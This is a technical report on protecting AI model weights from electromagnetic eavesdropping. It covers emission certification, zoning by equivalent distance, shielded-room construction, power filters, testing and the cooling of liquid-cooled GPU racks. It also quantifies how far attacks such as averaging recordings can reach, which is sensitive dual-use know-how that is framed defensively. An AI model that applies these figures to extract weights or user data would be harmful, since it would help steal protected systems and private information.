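The plan would need separate runs for loading a model, training, saving a copy and idling. Inference would need two runs, because a language model reads a prompt all at once but writes its answer one token at a time, which produces a different rhythm. The testers should also cover any reduced mode the server runs in after an accelerator fails. A model may store its weights in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and each format would probably need its own test, because NSA treats a change of format or code as a new type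 of red signal. An operator who later switched to an untested format might no longer be covered.

Repairs and upgrades would have these consequences under BSI's conditions:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| An accelerator fails, and the same listed part is in stock | Replace it and repeat the short test |
| The maker has discontinued that accelerator, or offers one with more memory | New product, new approval |
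| A fan fails, and only an unlisted model is available | New product, new approval |
| The operator adds a drive or network card | Approval lapses |
| The operator removes a faulty network card | Seal the opening and repeat the short test |
| A technician finds a loose gasket | Repair and retest would be prudent, although BSI states its rule on loose seals only for deliveries |

BSI's published conditions do not mention software. New firmware could change a device's emissions without any change to its parts, for example by changing a clock frequency or the order in which the accelerators exchange data. NSA's standard applies to equipment "after any modification", but it is unclear from the text whether that includes firmware changes.

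BSI treats a system assembled from approved components as a new product, so it could require approval for a whole rack of approved servers joined with copper cables. Fibre links would strengthen the electrical argument for separate approvals, but the operator would still need BSI's agreement.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate is evidence that one configuration, running in modes the testers chose, emitted less than the limit in a laboratory. In Germany, the buyer also knows that the delivered unit passed a short test. Elsewhere, a certificate's reliability depends on who issued it. According to the Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2019), customers often lack the knowledge or facilities to check a product and must rely on the company's own information. National authorities can let accredited companies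 certify some of their own products, and may review the paperwork instead of repeating the tests. The Council suggests that customers ask the national authority for an official certificate or other confirmation.

NATO's product catalogue lists vendors of low-emission equipment rather than individual products, so a listing there does not show that a particular device is certified. NATO also requires the catalogue to carry a warning that choosing from it does not guarantee a secure system.

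Model weights can stay the same for months, which gives an eavesdropper time to average many recordings. Averaging N recordings of a repeating signal can improve the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 10 · log₁₀(N) decibels. Kuhn gained 15 dB from 32 repeats. By the same formula, the 2 million recordings that Horvath and colleagues made from a metre away would give up to 63 dB, although the gain in practice would be smaller because the model's inputs keep changing. NSA's rationale for its limits was also classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limits leave enough margin to protect weights against such prolonged recording.

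A device that passes certification may not stay low-emission. BSI warns that hardware can lose its emission security through manufacturing faults, defects, ageing or manipulation, even when it seems to work normally. For example, a gasket can corrode or lose its spring, or a technician may forget to refit it. German rules therefore require checks before first use and at intervals afterwards.

Someone with access to a certified server can weaken its protection by loosening a shield, bypassing a filter or putting a probe inside the case. BSI requires owners to protect approved devices from unauthorised access and, if necessary, to have them tested again before further use. A company guarding model weights therefore still needs to keep a certified server in a locked room. After a suspected intrusion, it needs to search the server for hidden probes and have its emissions tested again.

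## How distance and wall attenuation reduce the equipment requirement

A site with enough space around its machines can use equipment that emits more, because the signals weaken before they reach a place where an eavesdropper could pick them up. In a practice called zoning, authorities rate a room by how much a signal weakens between the equipment and the edge of the area the operator controls, and they use that rating to decide which class of equipment may run there. The Council of the European Union relies on zoning with tested equipment, and on shielded enclosures, to protect its classified information.

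The rating is an equivalent distance. BSI's *The National Zoning Model of Emission Security* counts either the signal loss over a stated distance in open space or an equal loss caused by the surroundings, such as a building or a shielded cabin. A room 20 metres from the fence, in a building that weakens the signal by another 14 dB, therefore has an equivalent distance of about 100 metres.

### The German zones

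BSI matches rooms to the four device classes like this:

| Room | Equivalent distance | Device for information up to SECRET | Device for information up to CONFIDENTIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 0 | Over 8 m, up to 20 m | Level A | Zone 1 |
| Zone 1 | Over 20 m, up to 100 m | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
| Zone 2 | Over 100 m, up to 1,000 m | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
| Zone 3 | Over 1,000 m | Zone 3 | Zone 3 |

Many unmodified commercial devices meet the Zone 3 class, so a buyer who can provide an equivalent distance of more than a kilometre may need no special equipment. For CONFIDENTIAL information, 100 metres is enough. The buyer would still have to test each unit, which for a cluster means every server.

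Few sites have a kilometre of controlled land in every direction, but a bunker or shielded enclosure can provide the same attenuation. Such a room would count as Zone 3 under BSI's *Division of buildings and properties into zones*. If the controlled area extends less than 8 metres from the device in any direction, BSI decides case by case. The 8 metres is the radius of a sphere, so it includes the floors above and below.

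Ordinary walls provide little attenuation. According to BSI, only metal shields efficiently, and masonry, glass, concrete or wood of normal thickness is not a significant obstacle. This agrees with the ModelSpy experiments, in which a concrete wall made almost no difference. Gabrielson (2002), in *TEMPEST Low Emission Controlled Design*, assigns unreinforced concrete and brick no attenuation below 300 MHz and about 5 dB above it, but assigns a frame of grounded steel girders 20 dB on average. Attenuation varies so much between buildings that it has to be measured for each one. In the surveys that Kuhn cites, the loss between the inside and outside of a building was mostly between 5 and 45 dB at 30 to 300 MHz, and the field inside could change by 20 dB within a metre.

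### The American version

*TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993), an instruction from NSTISSC, the US committee for the security of national-security systems, starts from the "inspectable space". This is the space around the equipment where eavesdropping is impractical, or where the defender has legal authority to find and remove a threat. A reviewer then recommends the cheapest effective measure that keeps compromising emanations inside that space. Among other factors, the reviewer considers whether the information has long-term or short-term value, and model weights can stay valuable for months.

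The legal authority matters because a defender may be able to inspect land without controlling it. Friedman's history, *TEMPEST*, describes how an American officer in Japan was checking a 200-foot zone around his cipher centre in 1962 when he found a hidden antenna about 100 feet away, under the eaves of a carport at a government-run hospital. It was gone by the next day. Officials had chosen the 200-foot radius arbitrarily, as the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain.

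NSA zoned a building by measuring its attenuation in four bands between 10 MHz and 1 GHz and comparing the results with measurements between antennas 20 metres apart in an open field. The radio signals that researchers have used against GPUs lie between 1.7 and 6 GHz, so this method would not measure the building's effect on them. Current methods may go higher, but governments rarely publish them. Canada's latest guidance, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Emission Security (EMSEC) Guidance ITSG-11A* (2025), is available only through official channels.

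The 1995 American rules warned of a possible hazard only if ordinary equipment had less than 100 metres of inspectable space. The German table is stricter in this respect, requiring a Zone 2 device for SECRET information out to 1,000 metres. Gabrielson also lists a fourth American zone, which begins at 100 metres plus 20 dB of attenuation. By the far-field rule, that is equivalent to 1,000 metres, where the German Zone 3 begins.

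### Kuhn's signal-to-noise budget

The zone tables do not reveal the limits behind them. The 2005 budget for video signals by Kuhn is a public alternative. It gives the ratio of signal to noise at the eavesdropper's receiver:

S/N = (E · Ga · Gp) / (ad · aw · En · fr)

Here E is the strongest field that the standard permits one metre from the device, Ga the antenna gain, Gp the processing gain from averaging, ad the loss over distance (from 1 to 30 metres), aw the loss in walls, En the background radio noise and fr the noise that the receiver adds. The antenna gain comes from six small television-style antennas that would fit behind a window or in a vehicle. Kuhn allowed only 5 dB for walls because about nine buildings in ten provide at least that much. A person needs a signal about 10 dB above the noise to read text, so he set the highest acceptable ratio at 0 dB. With his values in decibels,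 the permitted emission is:

E = S/N + ad + aw + En + fr − Ga − Gp = 0 + 30 + 5 + 27 + 10 − 16 − 15 = 41 dBµV/m

Most laboratory instruments cannot measure a band 50 MHz wide, so Kuhn scaled the limit down in proportion to the bandwidth for narrower receivers:

| Receiver bandwidth | Proposed limit at 1 m |
|---|---|
| 50 MHz | 41 dBµV/m |
| 5 MHz | 21 dBµV/m |
| 1 MHz | 7 dBµV/m |

Good commercial instruments could barely detect a field at the 5 MHz limit. Kuhn allowed stronger emissions above 100 MHz, where the eavesdropper's antenna produces more noise of its own. In his conference slides, he raised the 5 MHz limit to 31 dBµV/m at 1 GHz. He kept it at that level for higher frequencies because dish antennas become practical there. This limit would apply to the known radio signals from GPUs.

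The same limits protect against an eavesdropper 10 metres away in a city, where the background noise is about 10 dB higher. If the eavesdropper could rent the room next door, 3 metres away, the limits would have to be 10 dB lower.

For model weights, the processing gain is the least certain term in Kuhn's formula. Kuhn thought other unintended signals were unlikely to offer much more gain than video does, but the 2 million GPU recordings by Horvath and colleagues give a theoretical gain of 63 dB, which is 48 dB more than he assumed. With that gain, his formula gives a worst-case limit of −7 dBµV/m in a 50 MHz band.

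### Trading distance for shielding

In the far field, moving an eavesdropper from distance d₁ to distance d₂ weakens the signal by:

Loss in dB = 20 · log₁₀(d₂ / d₁)

Increasing the distance from 20 to 100 metres adds 20 · log₁₀(5), or 14 dB, of attenuation, and increasing it to 1,000 metres adds 34 dB. At a site with only 20 metres to the street, 34 dB of shielding could therefore bring a room up to the edge of Zone 3, provided it works at every relevant frequency.

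This is much less than a shielded room usually provides. Kuhn concluded that equipment meeting the civilian Class B interference limits needs about 60 dB of shielding if the eavesdropper is 30 metres away. He added another 40 dB for an eavesdropper who can stand 30 centimetres from the wall at a quiet site. The total of 100 dB matches the attenuation in NSA 94-106, the US specification for shielded enclosures.

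The table compares the two targets. All its figures are this report's own calculations from the far-field rule and Kuhn's budget, not official values, and they assume no attenuation from ordinary walls.

| Distance to the nearest uncontrolled place | Calculated shielding to match 1,000 m of open space | Calculated shielding for a device at the Class B limit to meet Kuhn's criterion |
|---|---|---|
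| 8 m | 42 dB | 78 dB |
| 20 m | 34 dB | 70 dB |
| 100 m | 20 dB | 56 dB |
| 1,000 m | 0 dB | 36 dB |

The last column is 36 dB higher throughout because it assumes a device that emits as much as the law allows. Real devices often emit far less. The displays that Kuhn read were only 15 to 29 dB above his proposed limit. A kilometre of open space provides 25 dB more loss than the 30 metres and one weak wall in his budget, so at that distance the weakest display would meet his criterion with 10 dB to spare and the strongest would miss it by about 4 dB. This fits BSI's finding that many commercial devices, but not all, qualify for Zone 3. Without a test of each unit, an operator would have to build for the worst legal device, which means 70 dB on the 20-metre site instead of 34. Data-centre servers that meet only the looser Class A limits could need even more.

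Indoors, the effect of distance can differ from what the formula predicts. In one model that Kuhn cites, a 900 MHz signal loses 33 dB for each tenfold increase in distance across an office floor, but only 18 dB along a corridor, because the walls guide the wave. Between 20 and 100 metres, the signal would therefore lose 23 dB across the offices and 13 dB along the corridor.

### Near fields and wiring

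In the near field, the field of a small source can fall by up to 60 dB for each tenfold increase in distance. At 1 MHz, the loss between 1 and 20 metres could be as much as 78 dB, while the far-field rule gives 26 dB. Applying the far-field rule to a test at one metre would therefore overstate what an eavesdropper at the fence could receive at this frequency.

The error is riskier when a defender replaces distance with shielding. Walls that block radio waves well may be much less effective against low-frequency magnetic fields. Gabrielson lists a single-walled metal room as attenuating electric fields by 90 dB at 1 GHz, but magnetic fields by 48 dB at 15 kHz. No single distance is therefore equivalent to a room's shielding at all frequencies. Kuhn left limits for near-field and conducted signals to future work.

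Distance and wall attenuation do not reduce the equipment requirement for conducted signals, because they lose very little strength as they travel along metal. BSI therefore requires the operator to have sole control over power cables, air ducts and pipes throughout the controlled area. A room could have an equivalent distance of a kilometre for radio waves and still leak signals through a metal coolant pipe.

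An AI company that rents part of a data centre would rarely have that control, since tenants usually share power and cooling. If the infrastructure of a shared building does not meet BSI's requirements, BSI lets the organisations there either use Level A devices and follow its rules on distances and installation, or put devices of the looser classes in a shielded enclosure with a filter on every outgoing line. BSI's rules bind only organisations that handle classified information, but a company guarding model weights in a shared building would face the same choice.

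The American rules also keep equipment away from wires that could carry its signals outside. NSA recommended 50 centimetres between a Level I device and any black line leaving the inspectable space, and a metre for other equipment. A copper cable running from a server's management port out of the building would break this rule because it starts at the server itself, but optical fibre would avoid the problem.

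### A hall of 1,000 emitters

Zone tables and emission limits apply to one device at a time, but an AI cluster may have thousands. How much stronger their combined signal is depends on how the waves add. Kuhn explains that two unrelated waves of equal strength have twice the power of one on average, while two identical waves in phase have twice the voltage and so four times the power. The same reasoning gives these calculated totals for 1,000 equal emitters at the same distance:

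- If the signals are unrelated, their powers add: 10 · log₁₀(1,000) = 30 dB.
- If the signals are identical and perfectly aligned, their fields add: 20 · log₁₀(1,000) = 60 dB.

Signals from different accelerators are unlikely to align perfectly at radio frequencies. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 centimetres, so a small difference in position puts two accelerators' signals out of phase at the eavesdropper's antenna. Even if all the accelerators' clocks were locked together, the waves would line up in only a few directions. The racks also block one another, and the nearest ones contribute most of the received signal. In a hall that extends from 20 to 120 metres from the eavesdropper, signals from the far end arrive about 16 dB weaker than those from the near end.

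Low-frequency currents on the power supply can come much closer to the 60 dB case. At 20 kHz the wavelength is 15 kilometres, far longer than any hall, so if the accelerators start and finish each step of a calculation together, their currents rise and fall together on a shared feed. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the useful signal from an Nvidia H200 below about 20 kHz. Power supplies and backup batteries would smooth out some of this signal, but nobody appears to have measured how much remains on the supply to a large cluster.

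Running many machines together may not hide the signals from any one of them. In the 1950s, according to *TEMPEST*, American listening stations that could not control the 200-foot zone could instead run at least ten teleprinters at once, in the hope that the signals would mask each other. But Kuhn explains in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* that an eavesdropper can separate the signals of two identical computers side by side, because their clocks run at slightly different rates. Averaging the signal in time with one computer's clock blurs out the other. He read a laptop's screen from 10 metres away in a building with well over a hundred other computers.

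That method relies on a picture that repeats exactly, dozens of times a second, which a GPU's work seldom does. What 1,000 accelerators do to an eavesdropper therefore depends on what the eavesdropper wants:

| Target | What the accelerators have in common | Likely effect of 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| One user's prompt or answer | Little, if they serve different users | Harder to isolate |
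| The model's weights | Little, if each holds a different part of the model | Harder to isolate |
| The model's architecture | The rhythm of the layers, if they run in step | Up to about 30 dB stronger |

When an attacker tries to recover the weights from one accelerator, the other 999 act as noise. If they set the background level, the target's signal-to-noise ratio is 30 dB lower than if one other accelerator set it. Making up 30 dB by averaging takes 1,000 times as many recordings, so an attack that needed 2 million would need 2 billion. Servers running copies of the same model hold the same weights, but their signals would rarely line up because they process different inputs at different moments.

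The architecture is more exposed because the eavesdropper only follows the rise and fall of the cards' combined power, so their radio waves do not need to be in phase. Running 1,000 cards in step raises that power by 30 dB, which multiplies the range by about 32 in open space. ModelSpy worked on a single card at up to about 6 metres, so the same equipment could in theory work at up to about 190 metres from 1,000 cards. The true range would be shorter because the cards are at different distances from the receiver, the racks are metal and some machines may be out of step. No published experiment has tested this.

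For signals that the accelerators share, a limit on each device is therefore too loose by up to 30 dB. Stricter equipment would not fully compensate, since the estimated difference between Levels B and A is only 26 dB. Greater distance could, but it would have to increase from 20 metres to about 630. Another 30 dB of shielding would have the same effect on the radiated signal and would cover every machine in the room. The calculated shielding requirement on the 20-metre site would then rise from 34 to 64 dB for tested Zone 3 devices, and from 70 to 100 dB for devices at the Class B limit.

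## How a shielded room contains commercial servers

A shielded room is a closed metal box around ordinary equipment. Plain sheet steel can easily provide the 64 to 100 dB of shielding that 1,000 accelerators on a 20-metre site might need. But people, air, electricity, data and coolant have to pass through the box, and a badly treated opening can leak far more than the walls.

### Reflection, absorption and skin depth

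When a radio wave hits a metal sheet, it drives currents in the surface that reflect most of the wave. The rest enters the metal and loses energy as heat, which is called absorption. Gabrielson notes that reflection loss does not depend on the sheet's thickness.

Absorption does, and engineers measure it in skin depths. Over one skin depth, the field falls to about 37% of its strength, a loss of 8.7 dB:

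δ = √(ρ / (π · f · μ))

Here δ is the skin depth, ρ the metal's resistivity, f the frequency and μ the permeability, which describes how strongly the metal concentrates a magnetic field. Higher frequencies have smaller skin depths, so the same sheet absorbs more. These calculated values are for absorption alone, and assume that steel has 200 times the permeability of copper at the two lower frequencies:

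| Frequency | Copper foil, 0.025 mm | Steel sheet, 1.9 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 0.1 dB | 39 dB |
| 1 MHz | 3 dB | Over 1,000 dB |
| 1 GHz | 104 dB | Over 1,000 dB |

Reflection from a copper sheet adds about 78 dB of shielding against a distant 1 GHz source. It helps much less against low-frequency magnetic fields, which thick steel has to absorb instead.

No real room comes near 1,000 dB. *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), a US Army Corps of Engineers construction specification, gives 1.9 mm as the usual sheet thickness for welded rooms. It warns designers not to choose the thickness on attenuation alone, because thin steel can buckle or burn through during welding.

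Joints and openings limit how well a room shields. Krieger Specialty Products' *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide from a door manufacturer, describes a shield as only as good as its weakest component. If the walls provide 120 dB of attenuation and the door 60 dB, each square metre of door passes a million times as much power as a square metre of wall. Gabrielson lists the attenuation of a foil-lined room as 90 dB at 400 MHz, falling to 66 dB at 10 GHz. The foil itself absorbs more at 10 GHz, so the leakage is probably through seams and openings, which pass short waves more easily.

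According to Krieger Specialty Products, a new foil room provides more than 50 dB of shielding, a room of bolted panels more than 100 dB and a welded room more than 120 dB, but all of them degrade. US military specifications set lower long-term figures for bolted rooms. USACE associates them with 50 dB of maintained shielding and a life of ten years or less. NAVFAC's *TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), from the US Navy's engineering command, also recommends them only for short-lived protection of 50 dB. A welded room is therefore the better choice for a buyer who needs 100 dB for many years.

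Large shielded rooms are also harder to design. NAVFAC's guides for bolted and welded rooms cover only those under 50 square metres and refer designers of larger rooms to NAVFAC's specialists. A steel hall 50 metres long expands by about 12 millimetres when it warms by 20°C, so it may need expansion joints that conduct electricity across the gap.

### Doors

A door has to make metal-to-metal contact around its whole edge each time it closes. In the latching design that USACE specifies, a brass knife edge slides between two rows of springy metal fingers that press against it. Other doors use compressed air to push a wide metal strip against the frame. USACE wants the door to provide 10 or 20 dB more attenuation than the room as a whole, to allow for wear.

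Frequently used doors wear out quickly. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011) requires latching doors to last 10,000 cycles without adjustment or loss of attenuation. A server room door opened 50 times a day would reach that number in less than seven months. USACE asks for 100,000 cycles with proper maintenance, or about five and a half years at the same rate.

The fingers bend easily, and paint or dirt on the contact surfaces can break the seal. NAVFAC does not let builders of welded rooms use conductive tape, gaskets or cement to reach the required attenuation, but it allows metal mesh gaskets in doors that seal by pressure.

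### Air vents

Air enters through a metal honeycomb, in which each cell is a waveguide below cutoff. A wave can travel freely along a metal tube only if its frequency is above the tube's cutoff. For a round, air-filled tube of diameter d in millimetres, the cutoff in gigahertz is:

f_c ≈ 176 / d

Far below the cutoff, a tube of length L weakens the wave by:

A ≈ 32 · L / d decibels

Closer to the cutoff, the attenuation is smaller by a factor of √(1 − (f / f_c)²).

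A cell 3 mm across has a cutoff frequency of 176 / 3, or about 59 GHz. If it is 15 mm deep, it attenuates signals by 32 · 15 / 3 = 160 dB at low frequencies and about 158 dB at 10 GHz. A depth of 9.4 mm would be enough for 100 dB. Real cells are hexagonal, so these figures are approximate.

Commercial panels have similar dimensions. ETS-Lindgren's *EMI/RFI Shielded Waveguide Air Vents* (2012) lists cells of 3.175 and 4.76 mm. For steel panels with the larger cells, ETS-Lindgren's *EMI/RFI Waveguide Air Vents* (2026) lists 120 dB of shielding against electric fields between 100 kHz and 30 MHz, but only 25 dB against magnetic fields at 1 kHz. The formula assumes perfectly conducting walls, but at 1 kHz a magnetic field passes through the thin metal between the cells.

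The panel's frame also has to seal against the wall, so ETS-Lindgren recommends fasteners no more than about 10 centimetres apart. It also recommends a collar of rubber, canvas or wood between a metal air duct and the shield, to keep currents on the duct from reaching the wall.

### Fibre, pipes and grounding

Optical fibre passes through a longer tube that works in the same way. A tube 10 mm wide and 50 mm long has a cutoff of 17.6 GHz and provides about 132 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz. The cable must contain no metal, because a wire running through the tube turns it into a coaxial line, which has no cutoff and carries signals of any frequency through the wall.

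NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026) requires waveguides below cutoff for all pipes, air ducts and fibre cables. It covers rooms that must survive the pulse from a nuclear explosion, but designers also use it where ordinary TEMPEST shielding is not enough. A pipe full of coolant needs a narrower bore than the formula for air gives, because liquid lowers the cutoff frequency.

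The outside of a metal pipe can carry signals too. USACE has builders weld each pipe all the way round to a thick steel entry plate, so that currents on its surface flow into the shield. NAVFAC's welded-room guide also requires metal electrical conduits to have a non-metallic section at least 150 mm long, starting within 50 mm of the outside of a TEMPEST shield. Any signal that reaches the conduit then has no continuous metal path into the building.

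Grounding follows the same principle. NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (NSA 94-106, 1994) allows a single ground connection, with a resistance of 1 ohm or less. When the builder disconnects it, the resistance between the room and the building must be at least 10 megohms, which shows that there is no accidental second path. NAVFAC puts plastic film and hardboard under the steel floor to achieve this isolation. The ground connection is mainly for electrical safety and controlling stray currents, since a closed metal box blocks radio waves without one.

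### Power filters

A power cable cannot pass through a waveguide, so it needs a filter where it enters the room. The filter's inductors impede high-frequency current, and its capacitors divert that current into the metal wall. Both have little effect at the supply frequency of 50 or 60 Hz. USACE requires a filter on every conductor, including neutral wires and the lines for lighting, fire alarms and cooling controls.

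NSA 94-106 requires power filters to provide at least 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. Mains filters are usually held to a looser benchmark of 100 dB from 10 kHz upwards, according to *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* (Currie, 2023). Currie, a director of the filter manufacturer MPE, says ordinary interference filters are unsuitable because they typically work only up to about 30 MHz.

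The lower limit is expensive to reach. Each inductor or capacitor in an ideal filter adds at most 20 dB of attenuation for every tenfold increase in frequency. A filter with almost no loss at 60 Hz therefore needs at least five of them to reach 100 dB at 1 kHz, but only three to reach it at 10 kHz. The parts are also large at these currents. MPE's biggest filters carry 4,800 amperes, or about 3.3 megavolt-amperes on a 400-volt three-phase supply, which is enough for about 33 racks drawing 100 kilovolt-amperes each.

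Even a filter that meets NSA 94-106 largely passes frequencies below 1 kHz. Currie acknowledges that any unwanted signal in the band the filter passes will still get out. This matters for AI because most of the useful signal Gargiulo and Kulp measured was below about 20 kHz. A filter that starts attenuating at 1 kHz would block most of that band, but one that starts at 10 kHz guarantees attenuation over only half of it.

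Slow changes in a cluster's power draw would pass through either filter. If each training step takes a second, the pattern repeats at 1 Hz. An eavesdropper on the supply could probably tell when the cluster is training and how long its steps take. Recovering the architecture would be harder, since a 1 kHz band supports at most 2,000 independent samples a second and ModelSpy used 10,000. Individual weights affect the current for about a nanosecond, far too briefly to appear directly in that band. Nobody appears to have tested what an eavesdropper could learn from a filtered supply, so the operator should keep the transformer and its cables on land it controls.

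### What NSA 94-106 requires

NSA released the text of the specification after an appeal under freedom-of-information law. Krieger Specialty Products gives the required attenuation at each frequency, along with the figures from NSA 73-2A, an older specification for foil rooms:

| Field | Frequency | NSA 94-106 | NSA 73-2A | Foil room listed by Gabrielson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1 kHz | 20 dB | 10 dB | |
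| Magnetic | 10 kHz | 56 dB | 20 dB | 28 dB |
| Magnetic | 100 kHz | 90 dB | 30 dB | 50 dB |
| Magnetic | 1 MHz | 100 dB | 40 dB | 55 dB |
| Electric | 1 kHz | 70 dB | | |
| Electric | 10 MHz | 100 dB | 50 dB | 97 dB |
| Plane wave | 1 GHz | 100 dB | 50 dB | 72 dB |
| Plane wave | 10 GHz | 100 dB | | 66 dB |

A plane wave is a wave from a distant source. The requirement is lowest for magnetic fields at 1 kHz, where even steel absorbs little.

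A foil room that provides only 50 dB of shielding would be enough for a single tested Zone 3 device on the 20-metre site, which needs a calculated 34 dB, but not for 1,000 of them emitting in step, which need 64 dB. Gabrielson's foil room would just reach 64 dB at 10 GHz. Neither room would provide the 100 dB calculated for 1,000 devices at the Class B limit.

### Testing an installed room

Testing starts during construction, while the welds are still accessible. Workers pass a current through the steel shell and move a probe along the seams. NAVFAC's welded-room guide requires them to mark and repair any point where the reading jumps by more than 10 dB. It warns that a weld can look very good and still fail. A floor on the ground is hard to test because nobody can get under it, so builders may install test loops there before they lay the steel.

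In the NSA 94-106 acceptance test, testers put a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other, then compare the received signal with the signal when there is no wall in between. If possible, the transmitter goes inside the room, where the servers will be. For magnetic and electric fields, the distance between the antennas is 61 centimetres plus the thickness of the wall.

The testers check around the whole door frame and at every vent, filter and accessible joint. They also test at least one place for every 180 square feet (about 17 square metres) of surface, including the floor and ceiling. The worst reading counts as the attenuation of the whole room. A hall 20 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high has 640 square metres of surface, so it needs at least 39 test locations. Testing all 13 specified combinations of field and frequency at each location takes about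 500 readings, not counting the extra ones at doors and other openings.

NAVFAC requires the room to be tested with its doors closed and its filters under normal load, because a filter can perform differently when it carries current. It also recommends further tests after the interior finishes are installed, since a single screw through the steel can create a leak. NSA requires the room to keep its attenuation for at least five years without major maintenance.

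### Foil-lined rooms under ICD 705

Rooms for sensitive US intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), must meet Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), but they do not necessarily meet NSA 94-106. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), officials choose the protection for each site after assessing its risks, and some SCIFs have no radio shielding.

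Where officials ask for shielding, the suggested design puts foil between two layers of drywall and folds it 15 to 20 centimetres onto the floor and ceiling. A trade article, In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, explains why this design cannot meet NSA 94-106. The foil does not cover all six sides, the rules do not require shielded doors or power filters, and the screws that hold the second layer of drywall go through the foil. The rest of the protection often comes from distance to the site's perimeter.

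The sequel, In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, compares measurements from two facilities. One followed NSA 94-106. The other used an ICD 705 foil wall, along with shielded doors, filters, treated pipes and shielding on the floor and ceiling. It still provided 55 dB less shielding than the first on average, and up to 80 dB less at some points. The difference may not be due to foil alone, because the second facility had windows and its owner had asked for only 10 to 30 dB. However, the builders had not yet screwed on the last layer of drywall, which would probably have reduced the shielding further.

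Many of the leaks the article describes come from other trades. Contractors who hang pipes and cable trays from a shielded ceiling can make hundreds or thousands of holes in it. To fit a high-security lock to a 100 dB door, installers usually have to take the lock apart, which voids the lock's security rating, so builders install a separate secure door or a vestibule.

Shielding requirements for SCIFs may be getting stricter. The US Navy announced in 2023 that new SCIFs for its programmes would need approved shielding on all perimeter surfaces, according to *As RF requirements for SCIFs become standard*, a blog post by the contractor Adamo Security. An AI company that hires a builder to meet "SCIF standards" should still specify the attenuation it wants at each frequency.

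### What the room does for the servers inside

The acceptance test uses the testers' own transmitter, so the result does not depend on which servers are in the room. An operator can install any commercial model, replace a failed accelerator with a newer one or update the firmware without a new emissions test. Under BSI's rules, by contrast, a certified server would need new approval to use an unlisted accelerator.

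New servers must stay within the room's power and cooling limits, and any new hole in the wall needs treatment and testing. New servers may also use frequencies above 10 GHz, the upper limit of NSA 94-106. For example, a copper link that carries 100 gigabits a second using four voltage levels sends 50 billion symbols a second, so its fastest alternating pattern has a frequency of 25 GHz. The 3 mm honeycomb would still block that frequency, but the 10 mm fibre tube would let it through. An operator with such links should use narrower tubes and extend the test to higher frequencies.

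The shield does not protect against a receiver inside the room. It may even help one, because the steel walls reflect the servers' signals back into the room. A visitor could record the signals on a hidden device and carry it out. An implant in a server could send data out over the fibre link, or signal it by varying the server's power draw slowly enough for the changes to pass through the filters. The operator therefore still has to control who enters, search for hidden devices and monitor the network.

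An open door removes most of the protection. A doorway 2.1 metres high lets through waves above roughly 70 MHz, a range that includes all the radio signals researchers have picked up from GPUs. To prevent this, USACE specifies interlocks for vestibules with a shielded door at each end, so that only one door can open at a time in normal use. If both are open, an alarm sounds until someone closes one. In a server hall, the vestibule has to be long enough to hold a whole rack, or staff will have to open both doors to bring a rack in.

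## Cooling kilowatt-class accelerators inside a sealed enclosure

Bell Telephone's shielded cipher machine had trouble shedding heat in the 1940s, and a current AI rack can give off as much heat as about 100 domestic fan heaters. Shielding makes air-cooled servers harder to cool, though usually only slightly. The newest racks carry their heat away in liquid and need no air vents, but their coolant pipes can let radio emissions escape, because a pipe filled with water passes frequencies that it would block if filled with air.

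### Power figures for 2026 hardware

Vera Rubin is NVIDIA's current generation of AI hardware. In its June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU for performance comparisons, against 700 watts for the older Grace Hopper generation. A Rubin server with eight GPUs draws roughly 24 kW, according to *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide by the server maker 2CRSi. The server is only two rack units (about 9 centimetres) high and has no air-cooled version.

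The NVL72 rack holds 72 of these GPUs and 36 CPUs. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies liquid cooling for 227 kW per rack. A personal blog, manishklach, gives 187 to 227 kW depending on the power setting, and about 142 kW for the previous generation's GB300 rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* reports that NVIDIA has announced racks of up to 600 kW for the second half of 2027.

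Earlier liquid-cooled servers were hybrids in which liquid flowed through metal cold plates on the GPUs and processors, while fans cooled everything else. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* lists optical transceivers, storage drives and power distribution boards among the air-cooled parts in GB300 racks. Supermicro's *Liquid Cooling in the Data Center* advertises systems that capture up to 98% of their heat in liquid. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes Rubin as the first generation with 100% liquid cooling and no fans.

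### Air cooling through honeycomb

The air that a server needs depends on its power and on how much the air may warm up on the way through:

V = P / (ρ · c · ΔT)

Here V is the airflow in cubic metres per second, P the power in watts, ρ the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³), c its heat capacity (about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree) and ΔT the temperature rise. A 10 kW server with a 15°C rise needs 10,000 / (1.2 · 1,005 · 15), or about 0.55 cubic metres per second. The 24 kW Rubin server would need 1.3. That air would have to move at hurricane force, about 34 metres per second, to pass through the front of a case 9 centimetres high.

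Shielding honeycomb resists this flow, but sources differ on how much. NAVFAC's specification for bolted rooms limits the pressure drop to 5 pascals at 3 metres per second. HSHI Honeycomb's *Honeycomb Waveguide Air Vents* quotes 15 to 50 pascals at 2 metres per second. ETS-Lindgren calls the resistance of its panels minimal, while a 2007 IEEE newsletter calls honeycomb's effect on cooling air significant. None of these is a published measurement. Standard flow theory gives about 4 to 7 pascals at 3 metres per second for smooth cells 12.7 mm deep and 4.8 to 3.2 mm across, so NAVFAC's limit is realistic for a clean, simple panel. HSHI's range also covers thicker panels and smaller cells.

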